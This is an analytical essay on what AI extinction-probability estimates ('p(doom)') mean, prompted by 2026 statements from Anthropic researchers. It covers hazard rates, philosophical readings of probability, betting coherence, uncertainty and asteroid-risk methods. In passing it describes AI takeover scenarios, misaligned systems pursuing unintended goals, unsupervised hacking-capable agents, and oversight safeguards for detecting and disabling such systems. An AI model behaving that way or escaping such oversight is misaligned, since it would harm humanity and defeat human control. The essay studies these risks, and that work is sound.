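# Calculating the probability and timing of AI existential catastrophe

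## What does an estimate of AI existential risk state?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers, company executives and forecasters estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, which many of them call "p(doom)". They also forecast dates, such as the year AI will match human experts at most kinds of work. Specialists discussed both kinds of estimate for years before the estimates appeared in general news and politics.

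One estimate of this risk reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted in full. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

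Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and much of the argument that followed was about motive. Some readers saw Hubinger's reply as a blunder, and others saw it as fear marketing a few weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected "PR and marketing", as PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Others disagreed about the number itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" in an interview cited in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the number "a hunch with a percent sign". Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying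 your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a percentage from an alignment lead implies expertise and evidence that nobody has.

Those two objections are about where the 10% came from. A more basic question is what event it is the probability of. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert predictions are often too vague for anyone to mark them right or wrong. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) borrowed Tetlock's test, which is to tie the forecast to something measurable and give it a deadline. For AI catastrophe, a forecaster has to specify the outcome, the cause, the forecast period and the conditions assumed. Hubinger did this better than most. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to discuss, but he credited Hubinger for the plain words "kill all humans" in a debate where people use "existential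 risk" to mean very different things.

### Outcome and cause

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, joined the exchange with a looser phrase, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) asked which outcomes are similarly bad. Marks did not say, but Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a risk as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential afterwards. That definition includes extinction, but also outcomes that billions of people might survive, such as permanent disempowerment by AI systems or a totalitarian regime that has become impossible to remove.

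Unlike an existential catastrophe, a global catastrophe is defined in the main forecasting studies as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which today means over 800 million deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918 would not qualify, since it killed 50 to 100 million people, perhaps 3 to 6% of the world's population at the time. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10% of the world's population for what they call catastrophic risk, but they count people affected, so mass unemployment or a crippled financial system can qualify without causing any deaths.

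Under these definitions, every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe can be more or less probable than global catastrophe, because either can happen without the other. A plague that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild is only a global catastrophe. If AI permanently seized power without bloodshed, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

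Public lists of p(doom) values tend to ignore differences in what the estimates cover. Shendruk defines the term as the probability of human extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10 to 25%, but Amodei told Axios there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates from Hinton: a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" and, on another occasion, more than 50% for "the existential threat". We can't tell from the wording whether Hinton had a wider outcome or a longer period in mind the second time, or had become more worried. Herb Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that some people who cite a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Unlike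 most writers, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI.

The term "AI" also leaves the cause of a catastrophe vague. Grey and Segerie sort the causes into misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI; misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic risk, where harm builds up from the way AI spreads through economies and institutions, although no single actor intends it. They acknowledge that many real cases mix these, but an estimate still depends on which causes it includes. If two analysts agree on every fact, but one counts only misaligned systems and the other also counts a terrorist who designs a pathogen with an AI's help, the second will report a higher probability.

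Hubinger's post did not specify a cause, and the computer scientist Cal Newport suggested one in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Agents are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. Newport attributed the danger only to agents that companies run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and argued that companies could just stop building them. But in a follow-up reported by Sky News, Hubinger described the risk from present models as low and said the worry was superintelligence, which might arise as AI builds smarter versions of itself. No such system existed in 2026, so the record of the agents Newport described, which did exist, bears only indirectly on the 10%.

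### Period and conditions

Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, to September 2036. Marks spoke of "the next few years" and gave no probability. Within a week, Shendruk restated Hubinger's figure as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. This cuts the period by more than half and makes the claim much stronger.

By contrast, Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills 10% of the world's population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The outcome is countable and the deadlines are fixed, however reliable the forecasters are. The two dates also help show how the risk is spread over time. If both figures are at their ceilings, 90% of the risk up to 2050 falls after 2030.

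Conditions are where most confusion enters. An unconditional estimate is a person's overall probability, with every route to the outcome weighed in, including the chance that governments step in or that the technology stalls. A conditional estimate takes something as given. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, make a conditional claim: if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. The two kinds are related by

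P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe, if built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe, if not built).

If the last product is negligible, two people can both estimate the risk at 9.5% for very different reasons. One thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within the decade and a 95% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other thinks it has a 95% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. If they learned that a laboratory had built superintelligence, the first person's estimate would rise to 95%, but the second's only to 10%.

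P(built) by a given date is one point on a timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. People often mistake timelines for estimates of doom. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, on the current trajectory and without any slowdown (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is a conditional forecast about ability, and turning it into a probability of catastrophe would require Christiano's odds on what such a system would go on to do. The closest Christiano's September statement, quoted by Axios, comes to this is a warning that without more robust alignment humanity would permanently lose control of superintelligence and "most people could die", with no probability attached.

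Estimates often don't state their conditions. SJ Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, generally read the estimates they surveyed as assuming "business as usual", in which people keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspected that this assumption overstates the danger because it leaves out improvements in technology and governance, though they allowed that economic growth can also make the world more fragile. They also noted that an assessment can change the risk it assesses. Hubinger's assessment at least provoked a reaction, as Sky News reported that within days the British politician Darren Jones had cited it in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

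### The hazard rate

A probability over a period leaves open how the risk is distributed within it. The tool for that is the hazard rate, the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the total risk is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

A total risk of 10% over ten years gives an *h* of about 1.05% a year. This is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if people have survived until then. If the same rate continued for the 74 years to 2100, the total would reach about 54%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two periods associated with a 10% figure.

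| Period for the 10% | Constant hazard rate per year | Total by 2100 if the rate persists |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 (Shendruk's restatement) | 2.4% | 84% |
| Ten years (Hubinger) | 1.05% | 54% |
| Twenty years (Hinton) | 0.53% | 32% |

So Hinton's 10% and Hubinger's 10% differ by a factor of two in yearly risk if the risk is constant, which is doubtful for AI. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, which implies a rate that starts near zero and climbs. The 1.05% yearly figure is an average over the decade, so Hubinger's estimate for 2026 can't be inferred from it. Gowers mentions a 30% chance of extinction within five years as a view that is not extreme in some circles. At a constant rate, that would become more than 99% by 2100, but many people who hold such a view instead expect a single dangerous period, after which humanity has either lost control of AI or learned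 to keep it. If all of Hubinger's risk falls within one decade and the rate then drops to zero, the total by 2100 stays at 10%, whereas a constant rate would bring it to 54%. The difference comes entirely from what is assumed about the years after 2036, which Hubinger's post did not discuss.

### Where the numbers come from

People calculated the odds of human extinction long before the term p(doom) existed. Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed versions of the "doomsday argument", which requires no evidence about any particular danger. If you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%, and so a 95% chance that future births will be at most 19 times the number so far. Beard and colleagues found that such reasoning had produced estimates ranging from a 20% chance of extinction within the next century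 to a less than 2.5% chance within the next 5,100 years. The estimates differ partly because of the choice described above, between treating risk as constant over time and treating it as concentrated in certain periods.

The survey covers 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It grades each method on a four-point scale for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could use it), and utility for policy and communication. The doomsday argument scored well on accessibility and "Very Low" on the other three criteria.

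Other methods stay closer to evidence. When an event has happened often enough, analysts can calculate a yearly rate from past cases, as they have for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. When only small versions have happened, they can fit a curve to these and extend it to larger ones, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did to estimate deaths from biological attacks. Martin Hellman split an unprecedented event into steps, multiplying four probabilities to estimate the risk of a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war. Fault trees similarly combine the probabilities of failures that must coincide. Analysts can also use expert judgement, gathered through methods ranging from simple opinion polls to the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's. Beard and colleagues found no single best method, called for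 more use of Delphi and similar techniques, and criticised their own field for continuing to repeat poorly made estimates when sounder ones existed.

Evidence-based methods are poorly suited to AI. Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) Scribner gives as 99.99%, extrapolated from past AI failures, but Beard and colleagues note that this work yielded no probability. Hubinger's 10% is expert judgement in its simplest form, one person's credence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that it was not a forecast by Anthropic.

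Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the survey in the same year. Beard and colleagues had set out to study probability and leave severity aside. Baum's objection, as summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, is that the two cannot come apart, because an existential catastrophe is by definition an event that exceeds some threshold of severity. For any one kind of event,

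P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity exceeds the threshold, if the event occurs).

An estimate of the chance of nuclear war gives the first factor. The second depends on what happens afterwards, such as to harvests and governments, and most of the surveyed studies did not estimate it. Baum therefore argues that these studies do not quantify existential catastrophe as Beard and colleagues define it, which requires at least the collapse of civilisation. The objection seems right, and it also applies to AI. Hubinger's threshold is everyone's death, so the 10% must include some view of how likely a loss of control is to kill everyone, but readers cannot work out what that view is. Baum also noticed that the methods graded well on rigour, uncertainty and utility were graded badly on accessibility, so better estimates take more resources to produce.

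Analysts who use the same clear method can still disagree. Lipsitch and Inglesby, and separately Fouchier, estimated the risk that laboratory work on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. They used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but Beard and colleagues report that their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. A risk is calculable if analysts can derive it from a tested model or ample past data, so that competent people get roughly the same number. By that definition, the influenza risk was not calculable, at least with those inputs. Astronomers come close to that standard for asteroid impacts. Anyone who reads "10% within the next decade" as they would read an astronomer's figure assumes that the risk of AI catastrophe meets the standard too.

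## What does a probability mean for an event that has never happened?

An astronomer's 10% and Hubinger's 10% follow the same rules of arithmetic, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov reduced to three in 1933. No probability is below 0, the probability of something certain is 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. People can use these rules to calculate new probabilities from ones they already have, but apart from 0 and 1, the rules don't provide any starting probabilities. Philosophers have long disagreed about where those come from and what they measure.

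### Four readings of the 10%

Actuaries and statisticians usually treat a probability as a frequency, such as the share of heads in a long run of tosses. On this reading, "a 10% chance of extinction from AI" means that in a long run of civilisations that built advanced AI, a tenth died out. Nobody has observed such a run. If frequentists count only actual cases, humanity's frequency of extinction will be either 0 or 1, depending on what happens. They could imagine an endless series of Earths instead, but they would have no way to count the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) recounts that Richard von Mises, who developed the theory of endless series, accepted that "probability of death" means nothing when applied to one person. By the same reasoning, Hubinger's 10% means nothing when applied to one civilisation.

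A less strict frequentist could put AI in a class with other things and use the frequency for that class, but the result depends on which class they choose. The encyclopedia's example is a professor who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the rate is different for each of those groups. AI belongs to the class of new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Arguably it also belongs to the class of more capable competitors that a species has had to face, where the record is much worse.

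Karl Popper wanted probabilities to apply to single events, because physicists use them that way when they give a particular radium atom a 1/2 chance of decaying within 1,600 years. He treated probability as a propensity, a physical tendency of a situation to produce an outcome. The probability that Hubinger puts at 10% would then be a property of the world as it stood in September 2026, with its laboratories, chips and governments, and his figure could be wrong. Physicists can measure radium's rate of decay by observing huge numbers of atoms, but nobody can rerun history from 2026 to see how often catastrophe follows. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about the propensity of a single case can't be tested, which makes them metaphysical rather than scientific.

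A third group, which included the young John Maynard Keynes, took probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate this support as a matter of logic. In the simplest example, three objects each have or lack some property, and Carnap gave equal weight to the four possible numbers of objects that have it (zero, one, two or three). Before anyone looks, the probability that the third object has the property is 1/2. After someone sees that the first object has it, the probability rises to 2/3. But under infinitely many other weightings, the same observation also raises the probability, by different amounts, and Carnap later accepted a family of these weightings.

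On the logical reading, Hubinger's 10% is a claim about how strongly the evidence available in 2026 supports extinction. If someone else looks at the same evidence and answers 1%, at least one of them has made a mistake. People who argue about the "right" p(doom) seem to assume something like this. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, objected to Keynes's view because Ramsey could not perceive these relations of support and other people disagreed about them.

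Ramsey proposed that a probability is a credence, one person's degree of belief. This fits Hubinger's words, "I personally think". On this reading, the statement is true if it honestly reports Hubinger's confidence, and it doesn't require a series of Earths or a physical tendency. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same view independently. Berkovitz writes in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti also argued that none of the objective readings makes sense. The drawback is that a credence is primarily a fact about Hubinger, while people who read the post wanted to know about AI.

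### Bets and coherence

If probabilities are only degrees of belief, it is not obvious why they should follow Kolmogorov's rules. Ramsey and de Finetti answered with an argument about betting. They measured a person's credence by the price that person regards as fair for a bet. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event would be willing to buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a person a loss, even though that person regards the price of each bet as fair.

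Suppose a forecaster considers the first AI disaster to kill a million people, and gives a 10% chance that a misaligned system causes it by 2036, a 5% chance that human misuse does, and a 12% chance that one or the other does. These credences break the addition rule, which requires the last to be 15%. A bookmaker could sell the forecaster tickets that pay $100 on each separate cause, for $10 and $5, and buy from the forecaster a ticket that pays $100 on "either cause" for $12, so the forecaster loses $3 whatever happens.

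| What happens by 2036 | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays out | Net result, including the $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment causes the disaster | $100 | $100 | −$3 |
| Misuse causes the disaster | $100 | $100 | −$3 |
| Neither happens | $0 | $0 | −$3 |

Anyone whose credences break the rules is open to a Dutch book, and with some restrictions on the bets, nobody else is. De Finetti called credences that obey the rules coherent.

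The argument has well-known gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes. The forecaster can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of all three bets would give the forecaster a sure gain of $3. So losing money cannot be what makes incoherence a fault. Ramsey gives a better diagnosis, which is that the forecaster values the same thing at $15 or $12 depending on whether it is described as two tickets or one.

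Bets on extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A pessimist could instead take cash now and promise to repay more in ten years if everyone is still alive, but the terms would reflect how much the pessimist wants money today as well as how likely they think extinction is. A second argument for coherence uses the distance between credences and the truth instead of bets, counting the truth as 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. If the forecaster changes 10%, 5% and 12% to 9%, 4% and 13%, the sum of the squared distances falls by the same small amount in all three rows of the table. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. De Finetti proved an early version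 of this result, and the philosopher James Joyce generalised it.

Coherence is a weak requirement, though. A person who gives extinction from AI 0.01% and survival 99.99% is coherent, and so is one who gives each 50%. No bookmaker can exploit either of them. Coherence also doesn't guarantee that they will come to agree as evidence arrives. Suppose both think some finding is ten times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as it is otherwise. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by ten, which takes the first from 0.01% to about 0.1% and the second from 50% to 91%. After four independent findings of that strength, the first person has only reached about 50%, where the second began. They could also disagree about the factor of ten and both still be coherent.

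Most philosophers who accept the credence reading therefore also require a person's credence to match the relevant frequency or physical chance when the person knows it. These requirements settle what to believe about a coin or a radium atom. Nobody knows either number for extinction from AI, so a person has to judge the evidence instead, and Ramsey doubted that logic could supply that judgment.

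### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight thought that some futures do not have usable probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as in insurance. He kept "uncertainty" for the rest, typically cases where nobody can form a group of similar instances because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Grouping makes risk manageable. Knight pointed out that a business that knows the odds over a large number of ventures can treat its losses as a fixed cost. Nobody can pool the risk of human extinction in this way, because there is only one humanity.

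People who cite Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty often leave out his concession that it makes no practical difference when only a single instance is at issue. He argued that a person in that situation expresses an opinion as "so many successes in so many trials" and feels towards it as towards any other probability. He added that sensible people rarely treat one case as entirely isolated unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake, as it would be with extinction. By Knight's definition, Hubinger's 10% is not a measured risk, but someone who has to act on it once, with everything at stake, may have no better option than to treat it as one.

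Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked future events by how well their probability can be calculated. He considered roulette not uncertain, life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples were the price of copper in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention and a European war, which began two and a half years later. Of these he wrote, "We simply do not know." Forecasts about AI combine several items from Keynes's list, since they concern a new invention, its effect on society and the choices of rival governments.

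Keynes also wrote that, instead of calculating, people assume the future will resemble the present, take current opinion to be correct, and copy the majority. He thought the resulting consensus could last a long time and then break down suddenly, because so little supports it. This is a reason to be cautious when p(doom) values cluster, since people may have copied one another.

The credence reading leaves no room for Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that the two look exactly alike if an economist can find a person's probability for any event by asking what odds they would accept. Milton Friedman thought the distinction invalid because "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event", in a passage quoted by Mises Wire, an outlet for the rival Austrian school.

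In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist and military analyst, published a thought experiment that counts against Friedman's view. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between a bet that pays $100 if you draw red and one that pays $100 if you draw black. Most people choose red. Then you choose between a bet that pays $100 on red or yellow and one that pays $100 on black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow, because they know that exactly 60 balls will win.

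No set of credences fits both choices. If you prefer to bet on red rather than black, you should think red more probable. Adding yellow to both sides cannot reverse that, yet the second choice requires black to be more probable than red. Ellsberg had only put such choices to people informally, but later experimenters found the same pattern with real money. People will give up something for known odds. Defenders of the classical theory call this a mistake, while others call it reasonable caution when people have no grounds to state the odds. Either way, Friedman's "as if" claim is false for people who choose like this, and so is the assumption that each of them has one fair price for a bet on black.

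### Dividing up ignorance

Someone with no evidence could try to assign a probability using the principle of indifference, which Keynes named and distrusted. Under this principle, people give equal probabilities to alternatives when they know no reason to favour one over another. This works for a prize hidden behind one of three doors, but it fails when people can divide the alternatives in more than one way.

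The standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If you spread your belief evenly over lengths, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But a cube of that size has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if you spread your belief evenly over areas, the probability is 1/4. Over volumes, it is 1/8. You know equally little about length, area and volume, so the principle of indifference gives three different probabilities for the same cube.

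Someone who knows only that the yearly hazard rate *h* from AI is constant can also reach different probabilities of extinction, depending on how they express their ignorance. If they spread their belief evenly over every possible ten-year risk from 0 to 100%, their probability of extinction within ten years is 50%. If they spread it evenly over every possible yearly rate instead, it is 91%, because the probability of surviving ten years, (1 − *h*)¹⁰, averages 1/11 over all values of *h*.

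Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, found a similar shift in a published model of AI catastrophe. In the model, humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works: AI hits a technical ceiling, people ban dangerous research, powerful systems turn out to be aligned, or people detect and disable the ones that aren't (oversight). Someone indifferent about every step gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

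Grossi then divided oversight into methods that use aligned AI to watch other AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, the first kind cannot work. Someone indifferent between the two kinds should therefore halve oversight's chance of success to 25%, which raises the risk of catastrophe to about 9.4%. A three-way division, in which some methods depend on a research ban, gives 10.4%. Neither change uses any new fact about AI. The principle of indifference equally allows someone to say that, once alignment has failed, oversight either works or doesn't, which returns its chance of success to 50%.

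Grossi made the point more forcefully with the catch-all, the share of probability set aside for possibilities nobody has listed. If unlisted safeguards count as one extra layer with a 50% chance, the risk falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%, but if they count as four such layers, it falls to 0.39%. Applying indifference to the same model has now produced answers that differ by a factor of more than 25.

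### Ranges in place of points

One response is to use an imprecise probability, which is a range such as 1% to 30% instead of a single number, and to treat every value in the range as compatible with the evidence. Someone with this range would pay at most $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, would sell one for at least $30, and would neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

Ranges can explain how people bet on Ellsberg's urn. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person who compares the worst cases therefore prefers to bet on red rather than black. The same person prefers "black or yellow", which has a probability of exactly 2/3, to "red or yellow", which could be as low as 1/3. Ranges also let people distinguish a fair coin from a coin they know nothing about, whereas a single figure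 of 50% would be the same for both.

Using a range of credences can prevent a person from learning from evidence, a problem philosophers call inertia. To update a range, a person applies Bayes' rule to every credence in it. Suppose the range is again 1% to 30%, and a finding is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The range moves to between 9% and 81%, which is wider than before, but after three such independent findings in total it has narrowed to between 91% and 99.8%. Someone who claims complete ignorance and allows everything between 0 and 100% still has that full range after the same three findings. A credence of 1% remains in it, for instance, because a starting credence of about 0.001% would have risen to 1%. No finite amount of evidence will narrow this range, so a person who starts with it can never learn anything about the risk of AI catastrophe.

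The obvious fix is to rule out extreme probabilities before seeing any evidence. But the person then has to justify the cutoffs, and defending 1% over 0.5% as the bottom of a range is no easier than defending 10% over 5% as a single estimate. Grossi doubts that anyone can give even a range for AI catastrophe, because nobody can say how many safeguards the catch-all contains. That may be too strong, since a person who has thought about AI for years presumably has grounds to rule out some values, though the range is informative only to the extent that they have good reasons for both ends.

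### Does stating a number claim expertise?

The dispute over Hubinger's post repeated an older argument. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had already defended giving probabilities to unique events, including extinction from AI. Part of its case is that words are less precise than numbers. Trips to Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but not equally so. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance of a Mars landing than on a 25% chance, and "unlikely" could mean either.

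Alexander also denied that a probability expresses how much a person knows. A fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction and an unidentified process with two arbitrarily labelled outcomes all get 50%, although you know far more about the fair coin than about the unidentified process. Alexander wrote that people who want to know how much thought went into a number can ask.

Gold objects that most of the audience take Hubinger's 10% for an expert's estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology to rely on, whereas no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

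Gold and Alexander both treat the 10% as a credence, and Gold accepts that credences help people compare and revise their beliefs. Alexander is right that someone who reports a credence doesn't have to claim expertise. But people often adopt an expert's probability as their own, which is reasonable when the expert is a weather forecaster whose predictions have been tested on thousands of days. Gold objects that the public gives Hubinger the same trust on the basis of a job title. Alexander replies that people can ask, but that doesn't help much, since most people who saw the number in a headline had no chance to.

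A probability alone doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. Suppose the fair coin and the unknown coin each land heads ten times in a row. The fair coin's probability of heads on the next toss is still 50%, but the unknown coin's rises from 50% to (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, under Laplace's rule of succession. Hubinger's 10% would have been more informative with a list of findings that would halve or double it.

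Alexander's strongest evidence is the record of good forecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting team, might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. Events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, other skilled forecasters arrive at similar figures, and the team revises its estimates sensibly as news comes in. A trader who relies on such numbers also does better over time than one who guesses. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number a probability. Knight partly anticipated this point in 1921, writing that even when events are unique, one can group a single person's judgements and see how often they turn out right, though only within narrow limits.

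Extinction from AI lies outside those limits. Hubinger's 10% has no comparable record behind it, and other informed people disagree widely: Yampolskiy's figure is 99.99%, while Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to discuss. A trader's advantage shows up only over many trades, and extinction can happen at most once. The outcome will hardly test the number either, because Hubinger gave humanity a chance of up to 90% of being alive in 2036, and nobody would be left to check his estimate after an extinction. Forecasters can earn a record on shorter questions about AI, but it is uncertain how well that skill carries over to predicting extinction. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than ones about impeachment, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

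The essay is weakest where it applies indifference. Alexander claims that if you know nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, your probability should be 50%. A podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, criticized this claim, and the cube factory shows the problem with it. If you divide the future into "AI destroys the world", "something else does" and "nothing does", the same ignorance gives 1/3. The error does little harm to the essay, because Alexander goes on to say that nobody has zero knowledge. Most technologies have not come close to destroying the world, which is a reason to choose a low number, though AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so the number should be higher than for most inventions. Those two considerations still leave a very wide range of reasonable answers.

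Gold's remedy also has a drawback. If an alignment lead says only that AI poses "serious risks", the words carry as much authority from the job title as the 10% did, and readers cannot tell whether "serious" means one in ten or one in ten thousand. They also lose ways to challenge the claim. Because Hubinger gave a number, critics could ask what it was based on, convert it to a yearly rate and compare it with Hinton's. Gold's remark that Hubinger left college only in 2019 adds little, because if no field can predict extinction by AI, a longer career would not have made the estimate an expert one. Gold's objection is stronger on how the estimate was labelled. "My credence is above 10%, and I have no tested model behind it" would have answered most of the complaint and kept what Alexander values in the number.

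## How has science calculated the odds of unseen catastrophes?

Astronomers estimate that an asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about every 640,000 years, although nobody has ever seen it happen. They have a tested model and plenty of data on smaller events of the same kind, both of which Hubinger lacked. Scientists have also calculated the odds of disasters that had never happened, such as the atmosphere catching fire or a particle collider destroying the planet. Some of these calculations held up well, but others contained mistakes that nobody noticed for years.

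### Asteroids

Small impacts are common enough to count. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) cites satellite records of fireballs in which an object about 10 metres wide arrives roughly every 10 years, within a factor of two. Among the smallest objects, the impact rate falls roughly as the diameter to the power of 2.6, so an object ten times as wide hits about 400 times less often. If that pattern held from 10 metres up to a kilometre, the 10-year interval would grow 400-fold twice, and a kilometre-wide object would hit about every 1.6 million years.

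Astronomers can count the asteroids themselves instead of relying on the line over such a distance. Telescopes miss many faint ones, so astronomers estimate what share a survey would detect at each size and orbit, and correct the count. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), by David Nesvorný and colleagues, uses this method to estimate that 20,000 asteroids near the Earth's orbit are wider than 140 metres. Each has a little over two chances in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year. At that rate, one of them would hit about every 20,000 years.

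| Diameter | Estimated number | Average interval between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 metres | 6.5 million | 40 years |
| Over 140 metres | 20,000 | 20,000 years |
| Over 1 kilometre | 830 | 640,000 years |

The straight line was wrong by a factor of 2.5 at one kilometre because the real curve bends. The first row of the table also differs from the fireball data by a factor of four, which Nesvorný and colleagues admit is a problem. They suspect that small asteroids are darker, and therefore larger, than they had assumed.

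In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million asteroid orbits over 150 years, and three of the asteroids hit the Earth. Scaled to the real population, this gives a yearly impact probability of 9 in 100,000 for objects over 140 metres. One more hit would have raised the estimate to 12 in 100,000, and one fewer would have lowered it to 6. The team listed eight estimates made since 1941, and five of them lie between 4 and 10 in 100,000, although the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 50. Because the estimates changed so little as surveys found thousands more asteroids, the undiscovered ones are probably much like the known ones. Objects from other star systems could be an exception.

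To calculate the odds of a catastrophe from impact frequencies, analysts also have to choose a damage threshold, the size at which an object would throw up enough dust to dim the sun and ruin harvests worldwide, and then take the frequency of everything larger. The choice of threshold is much weaker than the estimate of how often impacts occur. The yearly probability is 1 in 640,000 with a threshold of one kilometre and about 1 in 33 million with a threshold of five. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave three kilometres as the best estimate, but its long-run average of 91 deaths a year assumed a much lower threshold.

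In conference slides, Mathias (2019) described the standard model of the global effects of asteroid impacts as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". Nobody can test the model properly without a large impact. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, notes that a government might mistake an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate, so even a fairly small asteroid could start a nuclear war.

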